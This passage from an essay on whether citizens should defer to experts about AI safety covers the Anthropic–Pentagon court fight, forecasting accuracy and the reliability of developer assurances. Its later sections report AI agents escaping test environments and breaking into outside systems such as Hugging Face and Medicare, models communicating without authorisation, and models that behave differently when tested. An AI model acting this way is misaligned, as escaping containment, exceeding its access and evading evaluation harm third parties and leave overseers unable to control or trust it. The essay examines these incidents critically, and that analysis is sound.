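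Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions it disliked. The National Law Review article adds that the ruling might cover a software company that can cut off customers for not paying. The law also requires officials to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but these safeguards are weak if judges readily accept such findings.

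| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Chance to respond before the penalty | Required | Not required |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's view of the other law, so the first two differences come from what Congress wrote. The next two are harder to reconcile, although the judges were reviewing different actions. Both courts also used the department's continued interest in a deal as evidence. Katsas saw negotiations before the ban as a sign that officials were not retaliating, while Lin saw negotiations after it as a sign that they did not really fear Anthropic.

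### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, so people with national security experience were on both sides.

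Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request and cited the company's own warnings about advanced AI. The government argued on 18 November that the case raised no question broad enough for the full court. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and American appeals courts grant few such requests.

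### Who knows and who decides

Neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Anthropic knows most about how the model behaves in training and tests, while the department knows more about combat and how often trained soldiers make the same mistakes. Suppose that Claude misidentified one target in 200 and human crews one in 100. Anthropic might be the better judge of the first figure and the department of the second, so comparing them would take both. Someone would still have to decide whether a machine should kill at either rate without a person's approval. The appeals court accepted the judgement of Hegseth, who is also a layman on language models. It deferred to his office and the advice available to that office, rather than to a technical expert.

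The government's best argument, made in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that decisions about war must remain with officials accountable to the president and the public. The piece adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The supplier's good intentions would not help a commander whose software refused an order in battle. Nobody elected Amodei, and Dahl's objections to guardianship would apply to a company that decided for the whole country how its army may fight. But they would also apply to a department whose judgement no outsider could examine.

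Anthropic can answer that it decided only what it would sell. An engineer who thinks a bridge will not carry tanks can refuse to certify it for them without claiming authority over military decisions. The department could still use another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. This answer is strongest for autonomous weapons, where the company's objection rested on what it knew about its own product. It is weaker for surveillance, because Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on whether privacy law is out of date. It would also be weaker if only one supplier were capable of the work, or if all the suppliers imposed the same terms.

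Even if the government's argument about authority is right, it supports only the department's freedom to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, a freedom Lin also accepted. The courts disagreed about whether the government could go further and bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that the department's power over supply-chain risks deserves serious respect, but that Congress had set conditions on its use. Judges are the experts on whether officials met those conditions, because that is a legal question.

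A citizen who wanted to defer would have to choose between two sets of experts who both have interests and whose evidence she cannot see. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million by admitting that its model was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. That risk makes the admission more credible, although the company may also have gained a reputation for principle. The government weakened its case by conceding that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Together, these admissions suggest that rival models may be no more reliable in a weapon than Claude, yet according to Hegseth their makers never raised the concern. The citizen can ask her representative how the department tests the models it now uses, and what error rate it would accept, without settling who was right about the contract.

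## Whether anyone is yet an expert on AI safety adequacy

Neither court in the dispute over Claude had to decide how reliable the model was, and it is not obvious whom the judges could have asked. The argument from expertise assumes that there are technical experts on the adequacy of safety measures. Anthropic's engineers know how to build a model, and evaluators know how to test one, but judging whether its safeguards are adequate also requires knowing how often they will fail in use, including against attacks and accidents that have never happened. Engineers and evaluators may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

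### When experience makes someone an expert

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career finding flaws in professionals' intuitions, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were usually good. They worked together for several years to find out when to trust such intuitions. They expected to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets out two conditions they agreed on. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

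Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because they had seen many sick babies and soon found out whether their suspicions were right. People who pick individual shares do not meet the first condition, since the price already reflects any public sign that a share will rise. Long-term political forecasters have the same problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

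Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century doctor often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions were usually right because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has met the conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, even though results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. Professionals may also be skilled at only part of their work. Auditors can be good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm.

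Their conclusions are about intuition, but AI researchers also run experiments and make arguments. Sound reasoning can reach beyond experience, as it did for the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the Moon, but they relied on laws of physics that had survived centuries of testing. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how training determines a model's behaviour, so any estimate of a rare harm depends partly on someone's judgement.

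### Building, testing and judging adequacy

People who build models get plenty of feedback. They can see from measurements within hours that a training run is going badly, and from a finished model's scores whether a new method helped. Engineers who have trained many models therefore have a good claim to expertise in training them.

Evaluators get quick feedback on some of their work. Someone who tries a jailbreak knows within seconds whether the model refused, and can make hundreds of attempts a week. But an evaluator who wrongly concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability may never find out if nobody exploits the ability or the victim keeps quiet. Even if the mistake comes to light, that may take months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among soil judges and grain inspectors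 but not among stockbrokers or intelligence analysts. One difference he noted was that soil and grain stay the same while people learn to judge them.

Feedback on whether safeguards are adequate against rare harm is much harder to get. Suppose a set of safeguards leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, and an expert believes the chance is 1 in 100,000. She has a 96% chance of completing a 40-year career without a disaster that would reveal her error. Attackers also change their methods, so it is unclear whether the environment is regular enough for people to develop expertise. That alone need not prevent it, since Kahneman and Klein think people can become skilled at poker and warfare, where opponents adapt too. But poker players can play thousands of hands, and nobody has had comparable practice at preventing AI catastrophes.

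### What tests show about behaviour in use

An expert on testing could still help to judge adequacy if test results reliably predicted what a model would do after release. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence with help from more than 100 experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, they found an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are not enough to predict how useful or risky a model will be. They added that even developers often struggle to predict which abilities a model will acquire, and that it is unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, leading experts and governments increasingly agree that the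 gap needs closing.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some models can tell testing from real use and behave differently in each. The feedback an evaluator gets from her tests may therefore mislead her, much as the typhoid doctor's feedback misled him.

Evaluators described similar problems in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that evaluators could learn much from their results about settings they had not tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford who studies evaluation, said researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She thinks evaluations are less accurate for systems of many interacting AI agents than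 for a single model.

The tests still have some value. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, considered them among the best evidence available, although he saw no single answer to whether they were sufficient. Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Even if he is right, he may not know how often a particular safeguard will fail next year.

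Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to spend five business days on GPT-6 Astra before its release but got only four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. More time would let SecureBio run more tests, but it would not show whether those tests predict what happens when people use the model.

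### How far AI researchers disagree

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. Some of this disagreement may be over what "doom" means. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the word can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human power, and that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

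Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for other causes. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. About two thirds of the replies came from academics and only 9%, about ten people, from safety researchers. Most of those ten had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field was affiliated with.

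Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Respondents tended to fall into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool its users could control and another that expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own and perhaps resist control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average rating of 1.29, while academics gave it 2.93.

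The least concerned respondents also knew least about ideas from AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety effectively should start by explaining its basic concepts.

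People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to study the theory. Knowing a theory does not make someone an expert on the world, as the example of the phrenologist Gall shows. Safety researchers were somewhat less familiar than the others with machine learning concepts, so each group could accuse the other of ignorance. Because the survey had a 10% response rate and included so few safety researchers, it is better evidence that the two groups exist than of how large they are. Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

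Individual experts are uncertain too. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in these experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Better measurements might not settle the matter quickly. Even where measurements of AI systems' ability to do AI research are improving, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement about what the results would imply.

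### Whether disagreement rules out expertise

Some philosophers argue that widespread disagreement in a field shows that it has no experts. Lackey sets out the argument, adapting it from Sarah McGrath's work on moral beliefs. If two people are equally likely to be right about a question and they disagree, neither has a good reason to prefer her own answer, so both should suspend judgement. Holding on to an answer anyway is irrational, and an irrationally held belief isn't knowledge. If expertise requires knowledge, neither person is an expert on that question.

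This argument applies only if the two people are equally likely to be right. Field's respondents had studied different things, so some may be better placed than others to estimate the risk. Lackey also describes a reply that relaxes the definition of an expert to someone who gives reliably true answers. Under that definition, one side of a dispute might consist of experts even though the other side disagrees. But citizens would still need to find out which side that was, and in a field with this much disagreement, people usually also disagree about who the experts are.

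Another reply uses Goldman's distinction between primary questions, which a field sets out to answer, and secondary questions about the evidence and arguments. Whether a model's safeguards will prevent a catastrophe is a primary question. Secondary questions include which attacks testers have tried and what the best objections to their methods are. AI researchers can know a lot about the secondary questions while disagreeing completely about the primary one. They seem to agree more about the shortcomings of their tests than about the size of the risk.

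Lackey's own solution is to treat experts as advisers instead of authorities. An authority mainly has to be right, but a good adviser also explains the subject, answers questions and responds to a listener's concerns. A citizen can judge how well an expert does these things even if she cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable. Disagreement between advisers is then useful, because each may mention something the other left out.

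In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a colleague who has seen the scans. The oncologist knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it as an expert, because she cannot answer the patient's questions about it. An executive who assures a parliamentary committee that a model is safe because the test team told him so is in the same position, even if the team is right.

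Lackey accepts that experts must be reliable even on the advisory model. Someone who is wholly unreliable on a subject is not an expert on it, however well he explains things. So if nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe, nobody is an expert adviser on that figure. A researcher could still advise citizens on which safeguards have failed before and on the assumptions behind an estimate.

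### What the forecasting records show

Goldman's track-record test is hard to apply to catastrophes, but researchers have tried it on related predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated risks to humanity. Some were experts on those risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions on many subjects. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

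Whether this gap matters depends on the acceptability threshold. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk equals the chance of the event. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the medians are

0.03/78 ≈ 1 in 2,600 a year

0.0038/78 ≈ 1 in 20,500 a year

HSE's guideline limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the experts' figure is above it and the superforecasters' is below. But if the limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, as in the earlier worked example, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year for the deaths of 8 billion people. The experts' figure is roughly 300 million times that limit and the superforecasters' roughly 40 million times, so a citizen who favours that rule could judge the risk too high without knowing which group was right.

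By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the predictions. Four of the 38 questions were about AI. Three covered scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts. The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

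| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on AI, but across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so a citizen would usually do better to follow a group of forecasters than a single one.

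Participants' accuracy on short-term forecasts had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-term risks. A citizen therefore cannot use these forecasting records to decide whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to believe.

More recent forecasts have also tended to be too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts predicted the best score an AI system would achieve on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the post said there were 15 problems, in which case GPT-5.2 solved only five.

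The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the longest software task a model could complete with 80% success would take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

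Forecasters sometimes predict AI progress accurately. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median predictions in another survey were mostly close. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for AI safety because a developer that underestimates how soon models will become good at hacking may prepare its safeguards too late.

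### Predictions about biological risk

Benchmark forecasts concern what models can do, but adequacy also depends on whether people can use those abilities to cause harm and whether safeguards will stop them. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% assuming AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% assuming AI companies also adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders.

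Citizens would like to defer to experts on figures like these, which estimate how much difference a set of safeguards makes. But the figures would be very hard to check, because such an epidemic would happen only about once in 80 years at 1.25% a year, and about once in 250 years at 0.4%.

The experts did poorly on the easier predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

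Forecasters made the opposite mistake about a later trial. Researchers at Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI models, some without their biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%.

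The percentages correspond to only five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more. The differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, so little can be concluded about virologists. Still, forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Experts who knew the test result could easily have misjudged the danger.

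### Experts on parts of the question

A supporter of deference can reply that someone who cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe may still know whether a particular safeguard failed or whether a test was sound. For example, when OpenAI corrected the health results in its Astra system card, engineers could establish that the test was set up wrongly. This is fractionated expertise, and it gives citizens a reason to defer on some questions but not others.

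People who are experts in part of a subject can easily misjudge where their expertise ends. Kahneman and Klein's example is the financial analyst who can judge whether a company will succeed but not whether its shares are underpriced. An engineer who has spent years improving classifiers may feel as sure about the chance of a disaster as she does about classifiers, and an audience may not notice when she switches subjects. Kahneman and Klein also say that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes, usually resist requests to go beyond their competence. A citizen could therefore ask an AI expert which questions she would decline to answer.

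If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, a citizen has no reason to trust her own guess, whether it is frightening or reassuring. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public scored far below the other participants, equivalent to about the third percentile. In the 2026 survey, the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. If experts have underestimated AI progress, the public seems to have underestimated it more.

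If the best-informed people cannot say how likely a catastrophe is, a lay citizen has reason to reject claims of certainty. An official who calls the risk negligible and a campaigner who calls catastrophe inevitable would both be claiming more than they know.

### Warnings and reassurances

It might seem that experts deserve more deference when they warn than when they reassure. One argument for this is that a single example can prove that a safeguard has a flaw, while no number of failed attacks can prove that it has none. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to have a serious flaw or not. A tester would find a real flaw half the time, and would report a flaw that did not exist only 1% of the time. The probabilities after her report are

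Flaw reported: 0.50/(0.50 + 0.01) ≈ 98% that there is a flaw

No flaw reported: 0.99/(0.99 + 0.50) ≈ 66% that there is none

A tester deserves much more trust when she reports a flaw than when she reports none, even if her skill and honesty are the same in both cases. If she improved enough to find 90% of real flaws, her reassurance would be right about 91% of the time. So reassurance can deserve deference too, but only if there is good evidence that the tester would have found a problem if there were one, and the evaluation gap makes that evidence hard to obtain.

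This argument covers warnings about something an expert has found, such as a working jailbreak that others can repeat, but not a prediction that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody can demonstrate that figure, and the people who make such predictions get no more feedback than those who dismiss them. The biology trial shows that informed people can overestimate a danger, and the o3 result shows that they can expect an ability to arrive later than it does.

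Many people would still act on an uncertain warning because of the harm a mistake could do, as in Rudner's argument. That reason applies whether or not the person giving the warning is an expert. But if describing a terrible outcome were enough, anyone could stop any project.

### Predictions that would demonstrate expertise

Experts could show they understand safeguards by publishing predictions about them before a model is released. An evaluator might give a probability that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within six months, or that the model will escape its test environment. Someone other than the evaluator or the developer would have to decide what counted as a failure, and developers would have to disclose failures that outsiders could not see.

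Suppose 10 out of 50 safeguards fail. A forecaster who gave every safeguard a 20% chance of failure would be right about the overall rate but would not have helped anyone tell the good ones from the bad. Now suppose an evaluator gives 15 safeguards a 60% chance of failure, and nine of them fail, while she gives the other 35 a 3% chance, and one fails. The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and success as 0. Lower scores are better:

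Same forecast for all: (10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.2²)/50 = 0.16

Evaluator: (9 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.97² + 34 × 0.03²)/50 ≈ 0.09

An evaluator who kept beating simple rules in this way, on both new and familiar models, could reasonably claim expertise on how safeguards fail. The tournament's individual forecasters, by contrast, did not beat such rules. The evaluator would still not have shown that she could estimate the chance of a catastrophe, since rare failures may have different causes from common ones.

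Trials could bring the evidence closer to the harms people fear. After learning the results of the laboratory trial, the forecasters predicted that if Active Site repeated it, 7% of novices with AI help would complete the tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Researchers could also ask experts to predict how much a model's safeguards would change novices' results, then give some novices the model with its safeguards and others the same model without them. If the experts predicted the difference correctly for several generations of models, a citizen would have much better reason to believe them about the next one.

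## How far assurances from AI developers can be relied on

Citizens usually hear a developer's assurance that a model is safe long before they can check it. They can still ask whether they would have heard the same assurance if the safety measures had been inadequate. If so, it is no evidence that the measures are adequate, however expert or sincere the speaker is.

### How much an assurance tells a listener

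Suppose a citizen starts at even odds on whether a model's safeguards are adequate. The developer's press office vouches for 95% of adequate safeguards, but also for 60% of inadequate ones. An inspector vouches for 90% of adequate safeguards and only 10% of inadequate ones. After an assurance, the probability that the safeguards are adequate is

Press office: 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

Inspector: 0.90/(0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

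The press office's assurance barely changes her estimate of whether a safeguard is adequate, because the office vouches for so many bad ones. Even if it vouched for every good safeguard, its assurance would raise the probability of adequacy only to 62.5%. If it instead halved the share of bad safeguards it vouches for, to 30%, the probability would rise to 76%. Its refusals are informative, though, because they lower the probability to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%.

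A developer may vouch for inadequate safeguards because nobody there has noticed the problem, or because somebody has noticed and the company keeps quiet. If it notices a fraction d of inadequate safeguards, and admits the problem in a fraction h of those cases, its rate of false assurances is

b = 1 − d × h

A developer that admits every problem it finds, but finds only 40% of them, leaves 60% of problems undisclosed. A developer that finds 90% and admits half of those leaves 55% undisclosed. So a citizen who is satisfied that a company's engineers are honest still doesn't know what share of the problems they find.

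Nobody knows these rates for a real developer, because nobody has a complete list of inadequate safeguards. Past failures can at least show which of the two rates was low.

### Challenger and BSE

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

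NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and ended the programme in 2011 after 135 flights, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more shuttles in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold because rubber seals might fail. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected, and the people who made the final launch decision did not know about the original advice. In the formula, d was high and h was low.

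For years British ministers told the public that beef was safe despite BSE, or mad cow disease. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger on camera. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, as a fatal brain disease that has since killed 178 people in Britain. The Phillips Inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, since officials believed the risk to people was remote. But they were also preoccupied with preventing alarm, and the inquiry judged their campaign of reassurance a mistake. Scientists advising the government had warned in 1989 that the consequences would be extremely serious if their reassuring assessment was wrong, but officials repeated the assessment far more often than the warning.

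Gummer was sincere, but a citizen who trusted him for that reason would still have been misled. Someone who wants to prevent panic will reassure people whether or not the danger is real, until the evidence becomes overwhelming. Both cases, though, are famous because the assurances failed, as are the nuclear accidents, so they may not be typical.

### Escapes from test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. Its monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing, according to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026).

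OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had both believed that the test environments had no internet access, and Anthropic had told the models so in its instructions. Neither company had checked thoroughly enough to discover the mistake.

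Anthropic began the review on 23 July and contacted the affected organisations four days later. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. In a letter to Amodei, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had also assured him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented them. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while it withheld its logs. Anthropic had said it was withholding most transcripts for now to protect the affected organisations, and was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts.

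OpenAI took longer to tell the Australian government about a break-in at Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses Australian officials' emails and texts to show that an internal OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June while researching medical spending, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 29 days later. OpenAI reported finding no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

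| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest break-in | 11 July | April | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| Affected organisation learned | By 16 July | 27 July | 10–11 September |
| Public learned | 16 July | 30 July | Late September |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Wanting to be sure first is understandable, but it leaves listeners as uninformed as deliberate concealment would. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September,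 at least three weeks after it learned of the break-in and while the Australian government was still unaware of it.

An assurance about containment was wrong at both companies. At Anthropic, the main problem was that nobody had checked. OpenAI also had trouble passing on what it knew. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. None of this shows that the safeguards on publicly released models failed, because the companies had switched many of them off for testing.

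### A published rating that proved wrong

Anthropic's assurance about its biological safeguards can be compared more directly with the facts. From May 2025 the company ran classifiers on some of its models to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Its February 2026 Risk Report rated the biological weapons risk very low. In August it disclosed that, until April 2026, the classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody would have seen a warning.

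Anthropic then had a model search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from the company's own teams or from people it had hired to attack the model. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless changed its February rating to low and acknowledged that other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

The harm was probably small, and Anthropic found and published the mistake itself. But a citizen who relied on the February rating was relying on people who had not considered the contractors, and their honesty about the risks they had considered could not have corrected that omission.

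Restricted access failed in a similar way. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026, and a small group in a private online forum gained access the same day. Bloomberg reported this using a source, screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. The August Risk Report also describes contractors who used Mythos without permission until an outsider alerted the company. The two accounts may describe the same episode, and in both an outsider revealed the problem.

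### The change to Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge from the version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

As long as Anthropic kept its old pledge, citizens could infer from continued development that it thought its safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, it may continue even if it thinks the safeguards are inadequate, so citizens can infer less. The company can argue that pausing alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead, which may be a good reason to continue but is not evidence that the safeguards work.

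The policy that dropped the promise also committed Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports, which outsiders could check. Without these reports, citizens would probably not have learned about the contractors. But Anthropic also sets the thresholds the reports refer to. The Next Web notes that its threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to build them, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may help such people significantly, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only that judgment might think the models had become safer.

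### When developers withhold reassurance

Assurances from AI developers have some value because developers do not vouch for every model regardless of what they find. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up revenue, at least for a time, so this is better evidence than a statement of concern would have been.

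OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in three months. It announced the first pause in August, after the attack on Hugging Face had become public and it would have been hard to carry on as before. The second followed an escape on 20 September during one of its own training runs. The second pause adds more to OpenAI's credibility because the company reported that escape itself. But the escape came less than a month after OpenAI had restarted its largest planned training run with additional safeguards, so any confidence it had in those safeguards was partly misplaced.

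Anthropic has withheld assurances too. WDBO, a Florida radio station, quotes the company's statement that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company wrote of its current models that "we cannot make that same assurance". It also stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of the break-ins, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

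In August, Anthropic published criticism of its Risk Report by one of its models, Mythos 5. It had given the model access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fully addressing them. The review took 24 minutes, and the reviewer was hardly independent, since Anthropic had trained it.

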